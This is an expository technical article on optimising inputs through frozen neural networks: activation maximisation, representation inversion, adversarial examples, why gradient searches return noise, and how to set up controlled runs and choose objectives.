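# Optimising an input through a frozen network to test what its gradients encode

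## What the test is and what its two outcomes are taken to mean

Input optimisation examines a trained neural network by searching for an input that makes it produce a chosen output. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. During training, an algorithm measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the desired ones as a single number, the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Input optimisation uses the same procedure after training, but keeps the weights fixed, or "frozen", and changes the input instead. For an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixel values, and a search might begin with random pixels and end with an image that the network classes as an ostrich with near certainty. For a weather model, the input is the state of the atmosphere at one time, and the search adjusts temperatures,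 winds and humidity until the forecast matches the weather that followed.

Researchers then inspect the recovered input (the image or state at which the search stopped) as evidence about the network. Feathers and a long neck suggest that the network has learned something about ostriches. Fine-grained speckle with an equally high score suggests that it has not, or at least that its gradients are a poor guide to what it has learned. Interpreting the result is harder than running the search, because the same picture can arise for different reasons.

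### Changing the input and leaving the weights alone

Write $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, $x$ for the input, and $L$ for a loss that measures how far the output is from the target. One step of input optimisation is

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L(f_\theta(x_i))}{\partial x_i}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The weights $\theta$ appear in the formula but never change. When the aim is to make some quantity as large as possible, the minus sign becomes a plus, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the rule that way. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies derivatives during training, supplies this one too. It applies the chain rule backwards from the output through each layer, and here it carries on to the pixels.

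The derivative of one chosen output with respect to every component of the input is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain it as a linear approximation. Near a given image $I_0$, the score of class $c$ is roughly

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

so a large entry in $w$ marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. The approximation is good only close to $I_0$, which is why the search computes a fresh gradient at every step.

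The Jacobian, $J$, is the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of each output. The gradient in the update rule is then $J^{T}\,\partial L/\partial y$, where $y$ is the output, and backpropagation computes this product without building the matrix. For a classifier that takes colour images of 227 by 227 pixels and returns 1,000 class scores, $J$ has 1,000 rows and 154,587 columns. There are therefore at least 153,587 independent directions in which a tiny change to the image leaves all the scores unchanged, so a target for the scores cannot single out one image. How unequally the remaining directions affect the output is a further question, known as conditioning.

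### Three forms of the test

The form that most people have seen maximises a single number: the activation of one unit inside the network, or the score of one class. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named it activation maximisation and wrote it as

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(\theta, x)$$

where $h$ is the activation and $\rho$ fixes the overall size of the input, so that the search cannot win merely by turning up the contrast. For a unit in the first layer, whose activation is a linear function of the pixels, the solution is proportional to the unit's own filter of weights. The recovered input is then literally a picture of what the unit computes. Deeper units give no such guarantee. Erhan and colleagues tried them anyway, in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, with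 nine random starting points per unit. To their surprise most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and some third-layer units in the digit networks produced things like digits.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to whole classes, using a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They started from a blank image and maximised $S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2$, the class score minus a penalty on large pixel values. They used the raw score, before the softmax function converts all the scores into probabilities. The probability can also be raised by lowering the other classes' scores, and maximising it gave less distinct images in their trials. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found the same, but say the softmax may just be harder to optimise through.

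In a second form of the test, the target is a complete output instead of a high value in one place. For a classifier, this would be a full list of class probabilities. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, applied this form to GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. Their loss was the squared difference between forecast and recorded weather, weighted and averaged over variables, altitudes, places and times. They took the initial atmosphere from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather, and adjusted it to reduce this loss. Over 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average.

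One can also match an internal representation. Take a reference image $x_0$, record the activations $\Phi(x_0)$ that it causes in some layer, and look for another image that causes the same ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, set this up as

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x}\; \|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0)\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

Representation matching, or inversion, tests what information a layer has kept. One inversion study traces the method back to papers of 1986 and 1989, long before anyone applied it to large image classifiers. In the classifier it examined, inverting the convolutional layers produced photographically faithful but increasingly fuzzy images, while inverting the deepest layers produced parts similar to those in the original, sometimes repeated at other positions and sizes. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing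 Interpretability* (2026) applies both class-score maximisation and representation matching to networks for computational pathology.

The term $R(x)$ is a prior, which builds an assumption about plausible inputs into the optimisation. Mahendran and Vedaldi used one that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, because natural images are mostly smooth. When they made this penalty a hundred times weaker, the average mismatch measured at the network's last layer fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled natural ones. The same frozen network, with the same kind of target, can therefore give either outcome of the test, depending on the strength of the prior.

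### Adversarial examples, from nearly the same search

When the search does not produce a natural image, it usually produces high-frequency noise, which is variation between neighbouring pixels with no visible larger structure. Olah and colleagues report that an unconstrained search for an image that excites a unit yields mostly noise of this kind, even with a carefully tuned step size, although traces of what the unit detects tend to emerge if the search runs long enough. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the same artefacts in searches that target a direction in activation space, and likens them to adversarial examples.

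The likeness is close because the procedures are close. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, also froze a classifier and optimised its input. They began with a real image $x$ that the network classified correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

$$\min_{r}\; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

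A change of this kind is an adversarial perturbation. It is small and found by optimisation, and it can greatly alter the output although it should not matter. Szegedy and colleagues found one for every sample they tried in every network they studied. For 64 photographs, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and people could hardly see the difference. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero, but a classifier still got 51% right when random noise of size 1 had made the digits hardly readable. Separately trained networks, some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the perturbed images, so the effect is not specific to one training run.

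The test differs from activation maximisation only in that it starts from a real image instead of a blank or random one, and penalises distance from that image instead of the input's overall magnitude. Dumitru Erhan, first author of the 2009 paper on activation maximisation, is also an author of this one.

### What people conclude from each outcome

The case for trusting a recognisable result is roughly that optimisation separates the causes of a network's behaviour from things that merely accompany them, which is Olah and colleagues' main argument for the method. Suppose a unit responds strongly to photographs of dogs on lawns. More photographs may not settle whether the lawn matters, since dogs and lawns tend to appear together. Optimising the pixels adds whatever raises the activation, so if no grass ever appears, the unit presumably does not depend on grass. *Probing the Probes* uses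 optimised images for this purpose. Images optimised for concept directions obtained from a classifier contained more background, such as grass around horses and roads under cars, than images optimised for directions obtained from segmentations.

Other researchers draw stronger conclusions. Zhu and Cangelosi maximised class scores in four networks and got red-and-black spots for the ladybug class and orange-and-black wings for the monarch butterfly. They infer that the class scores capture the global structure of objects as well as local texture. The spots only weakly support this, since a pattern of spots is itself a texture. In the weather case, Vonich and Hakim averaged the changes the search made to the atmospheric input and found a coherent large-scale pattern, mainly a stronger Hadley circulation (the overturning of air between the equator and the subtropics). They take this as evidence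 that the changes are at least partly physical.

Researchers draw the opposite conclusion when the optimised input looks like noise. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) state that recovered images should contain recognisable features of their class, and that if they do not, an attacker could use unrelated inputs to obtain any class. They used a root-finding method that relies on the Jacobian to search for inputs to two vision transformers trained to read handwritten digits, with accuracies of 95.7% and 99.8% on held-out data. The search returned random-looking images for which the networks gave the chosen digit a probability of at least 0.9 and each other digit at most 0.1. Pattichis and colleagues conclude that the networks are vulnerable.

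That much seems right, but it doesn't follow that the networks have learned little about digits, and the comparison by Pattichis and colleagues is evidence against that conclusion. A single-layer network with 91.5% accuracy produced images that somewhat resembled digits. The images became more random as the networks grew more complex, and the most accurate network produced the most random ones. Part of the noise comes from the method. The search on the transformers started from a random image and had no prior to smooth it, so some of the speckle may be left over from that image. For the simpler networks, Pattichis and colleagues inverted one layer at a time and deliberately added random vectors that leave a layer's output unchanged.

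### Three questions in one picture

A recovered input depends jointly on what the network uses when it processes real data, how its output responds to inputs unlike any real data, and whether the optimiser succeeded.

For the noisy digits, the last two questions have fairly clear answers. Pattichis and colleagues confirmed that the optimiser succeeded by passing each image back through the network and checking the probabilities. The output responds to meaningless speckle with high confidence, which matters to anyone worried about attacks. What the network uses on real digits remains open. Its 99.8% accuracy shows that it relies on something that works on such data, but the speckle adds little about what that is. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the general problem that the space of possible images may contain "fooling" inputs, which excite a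 unit without resembling anything natural, and that the hand-made priors researchers use to exclude them may introduce their own biases.

A recognisable image leaves the same gap, though it is easier to overlook. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) compared the activations that optimised and natural images cause in successive layers of a standard classifier, and found that the network processes the two largely along different paths. An image can look like a cat to a person, and score as a cat, without being processed as photographs of cats are. Scientific models add a further gap, between the network and the world. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that input gradients describe the learned forecast model and may misdescribe the physical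 system, even where the forecasts are accurate. The GraphCast result shows how wide this gap can be. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same altered starting states to a second model, Pangu-Weather, the average error reduction peaked at 21%, on day four. Some of the correction evidently carried over, but much of the 86% was specific to GraphCast.

A picture of the optimised input is least useful for judging whether the optimiser succeeded. Erhan and colleagues were surprised that searches from different random starts agreed on patches of 12 by 12 pixels, but with patches of 20 by 20 the search no longer settled on a single best input. One recovered image is then a sample from several, and may depend as much on the starting point as on the unit. Vonich and Hakim had a related problem with forecasts longer than about five days, where the gradients become too complex for a direct search. They solved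 it by fitting two days first and then lengthening the period in three-day steps. Someone who had fitted the full period at once might have blamed the network for a failure of the search.

A search can also reach the target without determining the input. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) describes network inversion as usually ill-posed, meaning that a solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may change abruptly when the target changes slightly. The optimised input can therefore contain noise even if the search has not exploited the network. In a later study of GraphCast, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) point out that such models are strong denoisers. Small-scale noise in the starting state may die out within the first six-hour step of the forecast. It then hardly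 affects the loss, so minimising the loss does little to remove it. They added a penalty on small-scale variation to remove this noise.

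## Why the optimiser can return noise

A linear network is the simplest setting in which gradient descent on the input can reach its target and still return noise. Its output is a fixed matrix times the input, so we can calculate exactly where the search ends and how long it takes. Most deep networks are nearly linear over a small enough range of inputs, and much of the noise in inputs recovered from a deep network has the same causes as in a linear one.

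### What descent does in a linear network

Write the network as $y = Jx$, the target as $y^*$ and the loss as $L = \tfrac12\|Jx - y^*\|^2$. The Jacobian $J$ is now the same at every input. The singular value decomposition splits it into a sum:

$$J = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^{T}$$

The $v_k$ are perpendicular unit-size patterns in the input, and the $u_k$ are perpendicular unit-size patterns in the output. Adding one unit of $v_k$ to the input adds $s_k$ units of $u_k$ to the output, where $s_k$ is the singular value.

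Descent acts on each pattern separately. Let $c_k$ be the amount of $v_k$ in the input and $t_k$ the amount of $u_k$ in the target. One step of size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta s_k(s_k c_k - t_k)$ from $c_k$. The right amount is $t_k/s_k$, and the error that remains after $n$ steps is

$$c_k(n) - \frac{t_k}{s_k} = (1 - \eta s_k^2)^n \left(c_k(0) - \frac{t_k}{s_k}\right)$$

Where $s_k$ is zero, there is no right amount, and $c_k$ keeps its starting value. Where $s_k$ is small, the error shrinks slowly because the rate depends on the square of $s_k$. A larger step size helps only up to $2/s_1^2$, where $s_1$ is the largest singular value. Beyond that, the error in the strongest direction grows at every step, so this direction limits the speed of all the others. A Jacobian whose singular values differ greatly in size is ill-conditioned. The usual measure of this is the condition number, the largest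 singular value divided by the smallest.

### Reaching the target through the wrong pattern

Suppose that a network's output is

$$f = a + 10b + 0c$$

where $a$ is the amount of a smooth pattern in the image, $b$ the amount of a fine pattern, and $c$ the amount of a pattern with no effect on the output. The three patterns are perpendicular and of equal size. The input gradient is $(1, 10, 0)$ everywhere, so a search that starts from zero can only move along that line. It reaches a target of 10 at $a = 10/101 = 0.099$ and $b = 100/101 = 0.990$. About 99% of the squared size of $(a, b)$ is fine pattern, and a person looking at the image would see noise.

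Suppose that in real images $a$ and $b$ vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The variance of the output is $1^2 \cdot 1^2 + 10^2 \cdot 0.01^2 = 1.01$, and 99% of it comes from $a$. On real data the network therefore detects almost nothing but the smooth pattern, the opposite of what the recovered input suggests. The recovered $b$ lies 99 standard deviations from its average. Descent ends there because it finds the solution nearest to its starting point, and one unit of $b$ raises the output ten times as much as one unit of $a$. Ordinary distance between images does not reflect how rare a whole unit of $b$ is.

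Multiplying the gradient by the covariance of the data before each step corrects for this. The covariance matrix has diagonal entries of 1 for $a$ and 0.0001 for $b$, so the direction of travel changes from $(1, 10)$ to $(1, 0.001)$. With the same network and target, the search then reaches 10 at $a = 9.90$ and $b = 0.0099$. This input is still unusual, since an output of 10 is about ten standard deviations from the average, but no other input that reaches the target departs less from the data.

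In this example the fine pattern contributes little on real data. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, give an example in which detection depends on the component that looks wrong. The first input channel contains a signal plus a disturbance, and the second contains only the disturbance. The best linear detector subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. Descent from zero to an output of 1 gives the input $(0.5, -0.5)$, although the signal never appears in the second channel. Covariance weighting gives $(1, 0)$, which is the signal. Kindermans and colleagues call the weights the filter and the signal's direction the pattern. In VGG16, a standard image classifier, they found that directions learned from data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than its weight vector did, so the difference between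 filter and pattern matters in trained deep networks too.

For a linear detector with weights $w$ and data covariance $\Sigma$, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma w$. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) start from this formula in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that the filter and pattern coincide only when the covariance is isotropic, meaning that the data vary equally in every direction. Photographs are far from isotropic, because they vary much more in smooth structure than in fine detail.

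*Feature Visualization* shows the same effect in a deep network. The direction of steepest descent for one objective looks very different under different measures of distance. A measure that removes the correlations between pixels reduces high frequencies, and it can be applied by parameterising the image by frequency. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether using this measure only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends. In the linear example it does change the endpoint, since both versions converge completely and stop at different inputs.

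### Slow directions and errors in the target

Descent can also fail when only one input fits the target. For example, a network with two inputs and two outputs might have singular values of 10 and 0.1. With a step size of 0.01, each step multiplies the error in the strong direction by $1 - 0.01 \times 10^2 = 0$, so one step removes it. Each step multiplies the error in the weak direction by $1 - 0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.9999$, so about 90% of it remains after 1,000 steps ($0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$). Removing 99% of it would take about 46,000 steps.

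The loss barely reflects the error left in the weak direction. With an initial error of one unit in each direction, the loss starts at 50.005 and falls to 0.005 after one step, a reduction of 99.99%. Anyone watching only the loss would stop there, even though the error in the weak direction has hardly changed. If the weak direction is a fine pattern and the search began from random pixels, the image stays speckled. If the weak direction is a smooth pattern, the image may lack that pattern.

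If the target is a noisy measurement, running the search for longer lets more of its error into the input. An error of size $\delta$ along $u_k$ moves the solution by $\delta/s_k$, so an error of 0.01 moves it by 0.001 in the strong direction and by 0.1 in the weak one. After 1,000 steps, only about a tenth of that 0.1 has entered the input. Stopping early therefore keeps out most of the error in the weak direction, but also most of the signal there.

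Depth tends to make conditioning worse, because the Jacobian of a deep network is a product of one matrix per layer. If one direction gains 10% on another in every layer, then after 50 layers the ratio between them is 117, and the speeds of recovery differ by a factor of nearly 14,000. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) proved that when layers have random weights and randomly inactive units, the ratios between the Jacobian's leading singular values grow exponentially with depth. The theorem covers untrained networks without skip connections. To illustrate what happens during training, they used a ten-layer network on an artificial task, and its leading singular values also separated.

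*P-Flow* (2026) describes similar compounding in generative models that build an image through many small steps. When the starting point is optimised through all these steps, every part of the gradient outside the dominant singular direction shrinks exponentially. Slow directions are probably common in image classifiers too. *Feature Visualization* reports that its images kept improving as the number of optimisation steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the searches were still far from converged.

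### Starting noise, over-response and grid patterns

Starting noise is the part of the initial input that the search leaves in place because changing it would not improve the objective. It is uninformative about what the network has learned. In the colour-image classifier described earlier, small changes in nearly all input directions do not change the scores. If that network were linear, a perfectly successful search would on average leave more than 99% of a random start's squared norm in place. The search also barely changes the input along directions with very small singular values in any practical number of steps.

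In over-response, the case of the fine pattern $b$, a small amount of something rare in real data changes the output a lot. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, measured how few input directions can be responsible. Their network classified 784-pixel images of handwritten digits with 99.48% accuracy. An automated set of attacks, allowed to change each image by up to 10% of its overall size, succeeded on 28.01% of the images. They then used the network's weights and its pattern of active units to compute seven sensitive directions for each image, and removed those directions from the perturbations. This reduced the attacks' success rate to 9.20%, compared with 25.42% when seven random directions were removed instead.

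Such directions need not look like noise. Johnson and Rim compare some of their altered digits to smudged pencil. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, were most sensitive to high frequencies, but those trained on the larger images of TinyImageNet and ImageNet were most sensitive to low and middle ones. So for ImageNet classifiers, over-response alone does not explain why unconstrained searches return so much fine speckle.

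The noise also comes partly from how these networks shrink an image as they process it. A convolution slides a small block of weights across the image, and with a stride of 2 it moves two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a 16-by-16 image and a 2-by-2 block with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. At stride 2, each pixel is multiplied by only one weight, so the gradient of the summed output with respect to that pixel equals that weight. Whatever the image shows, the gradient is therefore −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 everywhere else.

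Blocks that overlap unevenly have a similar effect. With a block three pixels wide and a stride of 2, some pixels fall under two positions of the block and their neighbours under one. In two dimensions, some pixels are covered four times as often as others, as Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) point out in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. They analysed deconvolution in networks that generate images, but backpropagation through a strided convolution performs the same operation. The extreme case is a one-pixel block with a stride of 2, which occurs inside the common classifiers ResNet34 and ResNet50. It uses a quarter of its input positions and passes no gradient to the rest. According to *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023), this adds noise when gradient descent reconstructs an image.

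Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, sends the gradient back only to that value's position and produces a less regular pattern. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the gradient at successive layers of a ResNet50 and found that its high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so training cannot be the main cause. Replacing max-pooling with averaging greatly reduced the high-frequency content.

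Researchers disagree about whether this grain is an artefact. Muzellec and colleagues filtered the high frequencies out of the gradient and found that the rest predicted how the output responds to small changes in the input almost as well as the full gradient did. They therefore regard the high frequencies as uninformative. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the grain reflects the network's real reliance on high frequencies. They trained otherwise identical networks with smoother or sharper versions of ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. Sharper versions produced grainier gradients on average across three small-image datasets, one of which was tested at two image sizes.

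An experiment by Herdt and colleagues suggests that the checkerboard pattern, at least, is part of what the network computes. They averaged most of the strided convolutions over four one-pixel shifts, which removes the checkerboard from the gradient but also changes the network's output. On ImageNet, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 73.0%, and ResNet34's from 73.3% to 53.3%. Some pixels affect the output more than their neighbours, and an optimiser can exploit that. But the pattern comes from the layout of the layers and is there before training, so finding it in a recovered input is poor evidence about what the network has learned.

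### Removing one component at a time

One can find out which kind of noise is present by removing part of the recovered input and measuring how much the output changes. If the search in the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$ had started at $c = 5$, it would have ended at $(0.099, 0.990, 5)$, and 96% of the recovered input's squared size would be starting noise. Removing $c$ would leave the output at 10, while removing $b$ would reduce it to 0.099.

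| Noise | Part to remove | Change in output | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | The part in directions with zero or tiny singular values | Almost none | Differs with every random start |
| Over-response | The part along the largest singular values | Large | Many standard deviations beyond its size in real data |
| Grid pattern | The part that repeats every 2, 4 or 8 pixels | Often large | Same spacing in the gradient of an untrained copy |

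The last column is necessary because a large change in output does not by itself identify noise. Deleting the neck from a picture of an ostrich would also lower the ostrich score. $b$ counts as over-response because it has a large effect and a size of 99 standard deviations. Grid patterns can also be tested by shifting the image by a small random number of pixels at each step of the search. Odena and colleagues found that these shifts cancel part of the checkerboard, whereas a pattern that excites the network wherever it appears should remain.

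The check takes little compute for a digit classifier. Ten backward passes, one for each score, give the whole Jacobian at the recovered input, and simple linear algebra then separates out the part of the image that does not affect the scores. Running this check on the random-looking digits that Pattichis and colleagues recovered from vision transformers would help show how much of the speckle was left over from the random starting image.

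In a deep network, the removed part may be so large that the Jacobian changes along the way, so it is safer to remove a tenth at a time and recompute the Jacobian after each step. One should also remove a random component of the same size for comparison, as Johnson and Rim did. Without the 25.42% they got with random directions, the fall to 9.20% would be hard to interpret.

### Where the linear account stops

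A ReLU network is exactly linear, apart from a constant, as long as the same units stay active. Johnson and Rim show that when the input crosses a boundary where one unit switches on or off, the Jacobian changes by a rank-one matrix. A few crossings may leave the sensitive directions nearly intact, but many can replace them. When Johnson and Rim trained a network to resist changes along directions computed at the original image, it did as well as a network given standard adversarial training for perturbations of up to about 1% of the image's size, but was almost 16 percentage points behind at 15%. A search that turns random pixels into an ostrich moves the input much further than that and passes through many regions with different insensitive directions, so it may erase starting noise that a single linear map would have left unchanged.

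The gradient can also become misleading within a very short distance. In $g(x) = \sin x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the second term never changes the output by more than 0.02. But differentiation multiplies each wave by its frequency, so the second term contributes up to 10 to the derivative, while the first contributes at most 1. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) attributes the noisy look of gradient maps to this bias towards high frequencies. The linear approximation predicts a large gain from following the ripple, but the ripple can add no more than 0.02, and ascent with tiny steps stops at the nearest small crest. *Gradient Residual Connections* (2026) gives conditions under which the gradients at two neighbouring points of such a function are nearly opposite. Singular values measured at one point then can't be relied on at the next.

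Covariance weighting also needs adjusting in a non-linear network, because the relevant patterns differ from one input to another. Gjølbye and colleagues fit a linear model around a single input and weight it by the covariance of nearby training examples. In their test problem, the plain gradient gave substantial importance to a channel that contained only a disturbance, while their method gave it almost none. The method needs enough real examples near the input, and the random pixels where many searches begin rarely have them.

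## Setting up a run and its controls

The starting point, the objective and the stopping rule all affect how much noise a search returns, so anyone running the test should fix them in advance and use the same settings for the controls.

1. Freeze the weights and turn off anything random inside the network, such as dropout.
2. Choose the target (one class, a complete output or a set of internal activations) and the value that counts as success, for example a probability of 0.9.
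3. Choose the objective, which is the formula that turns the target into a single number to raise or lower.
4. Choose the allowed set of inputs, such as pixel values from 0 to 1, and any prior.
5. Choose a starting input and record the random seed.
6. Compute the gradient, take a step, bring the input back into the allowed set, and record the objective and the outputs. Repeat.
7. Save the input when it first meets the target, and again when the objective stops improving or the step limit runs out.
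8. Convert the saved input to the form that people will look at, pass it through the network again, and record whether it still meets the target.
9. Repeat steps 5 to 8 from other starting inputs, and then on the control networks.

Step 8 guards against a common mistake. If the search leaves some pixels outside the displayable range, an image viewer will clip or rescale them, and people will then judge a different image from the one the network processed.

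### Starting point, allowed set and stopping rule

A random start contains nothing of the target, so any ostrich in the result must come from the network or the prior. But it also means the search begins with a noisy image, far from any real data. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that even the best possible classifier is undefined away from the data, because every class has probability zero there. Two networks that agree on all photographs can respond quite differently to random pixels. A uniform grey start avoids the noise but gives only one run, unless one adds a little noise to vary it.

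Starting from a real example puts the search where the network's behaviour is well defined, but the result tends to keep features of that example. In earlier work, Pattichis and colleagues started from training images that already scored well for the wanted digit, and the results stayed close to the training data. A clear digit obtained that way mostly reflects the starting image. It is better to start from an example of a different class and examine only what changes.

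The allowed set matters most when the start is random. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) notes that extreme pixels can produce high activations if pixel values are not limited. The simplest remedy is to clip the pixels after every step. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) instead optimises an unrestricted variable $z$ and sets $x = \tanh(z)$, which keeps every value between −1 and 1. Under plain gradient descent, however, this multiplies the speed of each pixel by $(1-x^2)^2$, so a pixel at 0.99 moves about 2,500 times more slowly than one at 0, and extreme values in the start tend to persist. Many recipes also add priors, and the control runs need the same ones. For example, *SALVE* (2025), which visualises features inside image networks, penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbours, and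 transforms the image randomly at every step.

Stopping at a threshold keeps the input near its start, which limits over-response but leaves most of the starting noise. Continuing to convergence gives slow directions time to develop, but also gives the search more time to exploit the network. A raw class score may never converge, since it can keep rising as long as the allowed set permits. Saving both inputs, as in step 7, takes no extra work and shows how much the result depends on the stopping rule.

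### Why the choice of class score matters

Write $f_i(x)$ for the raw score of class $i$ and $p_i$ for the probability that the softmax computes from the scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the gradient of a raw score can be almost anything without affecting a single prediction. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every score, so that $\tilde f_i = f_i + g$. Then

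$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{f_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i$$

$$\nabla \tilde f_i = \nabla f_i + \nabla g$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds $\nabla g$ to every score's gradient. If $g$ were a large number times the input's resemblance to a picture of a teapot, maximising any class score would produce an image of a teapot, although the network would classify every image exactly as before.

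The logarithm of the probability does not have this problem. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

Adding $g$ contributes $\nabla g$ to the first term and $\sum_j p_j \nabla g$ to the second. The sum equals $\nabla g$ because the probabilities sum to 1, so the two contributions cancel. $g$ also cancels in the gradient of any other objective that depends only on probabilities or on differences between scores.

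| Objective | Does a shared $g$ change its gradient? | Behaviour during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score $f_i$ | Yes | Need not level off |
| Squared error on a list of raw scores | Yes | Levels off at the target |
| Probability $p_i$ | No | Very small gradient when $p_i$ is near 0 or 1 |
| Log-probability, or cross-entropy loss | No | Gradient fades as $p_i$ approaches 1 |
| Difference of two scores, $f_i - f_j$ | No | Need not level off, and ignores all other classes |

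Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified the image classifier VGG19 by adding to every class score ten times the summed activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer. Its predictions stayed the same. But Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to draw a heatmap of the important regions, now highlighted the top-left corner when applied to raw scores, whether the image showed a football, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. They also show that the training loss has zero derivative with respect to the added term, so further training would not remove it.

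That was deliberate sabotage, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces a $g$ as misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret provide evidence that accuracy constrains score gradients only loosely. They trained versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, generated images by maximising raw scores, and asked a separately trained classifier to identify them. The standard version was 78.01% accurate, and the separate classifier recognised 59.47% of its images. Another version, trained with a term that made its scores a worse model of how real images are distributed, was still 74.87% accurate, but the separate classifier recognised only 16.40% of its images. The two networks differ in more than a shared $g$, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, but it shows that the recovered images can deteriorate far more than the predictions.

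Raw scores can still be useful because, as Simonyan and colleagues noted, they do not depend on the other classes. In an example from *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a network's three most likely classes for a photograph were all kinds of elephant. Maps of the evidence for similar classes looked much alike when based on raw scores, but quite different when based on probabilities. A log-probability rewards whatever separates one kind of elephant from the others, so it may be less useful for seeing what the network associates with elephants in general.

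Simonyan and colleagues got poor images from probabilities, but this is weaker evidence because they maximised $p_i$ and not $\log p_i$. The gradient of $p_i$ is $p_i$ times the gradient of $\log p_i$. If there are 1,000 classes and all are about equally likely at the start, the gradient of $p_i$ is about a thousand times smaller, and a search with an ordinary step size would hardly move. The gradient of $\log p_i$ shrinks later in the search, because it contains the factor $1 - p_i$, which is nearly zero once the network is confident. Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*. They correct generated images with the gradient of a classifier's log-probability, which drops to zero once an image reaches the right class.

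Log-probability is the better default for a claim about what the network predicts, with a raw-score run from the same starts as a comparison. However, Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the ripple problem described earlier can distort the log-probability gradient too. Weather models such as GraphCast don't have the problem of a shared $g$, because their outputs are the forecast and adding anything to them would change the predictions.

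### Root-finding in place of descent

Pattichis and colleagues did not use plain descent to recover their random-looking but high-scoring digits from vision transformers. They treated inversion as solving an equation, and used the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm for up to 30 iterations. In its standard form, each step solves

$$(J^{T}J + \mu I)\,\delta = J^{T}\left(y^* - f(x)\right)$$

for the change $\delta$, where $\mu$ is a small damping number. In a linear network, one step multiplies the error along a direction with singular value $s$ by $\mu/(s^2+\mu)$. Take the earlier example with singular values of 10 and 0.1, and let $\mu = 0.01$. The error in the strong direction falls to a ten-thousandth of its size in one step, and the error in the weak direction halves. Seven steps remove 99% of the weak error, where plain descent needed about 46,000.

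Root-finding therefore largely removes slow convergence as a source of noise. It does not reduce starting noise, since the factor is exactly 1 for $s = 0$, and it makes errors in the target worse, because they enter the weak directions just as quickly. If the final image misses the target, the method returns an error instead of the image. This rule suits any version of the test.

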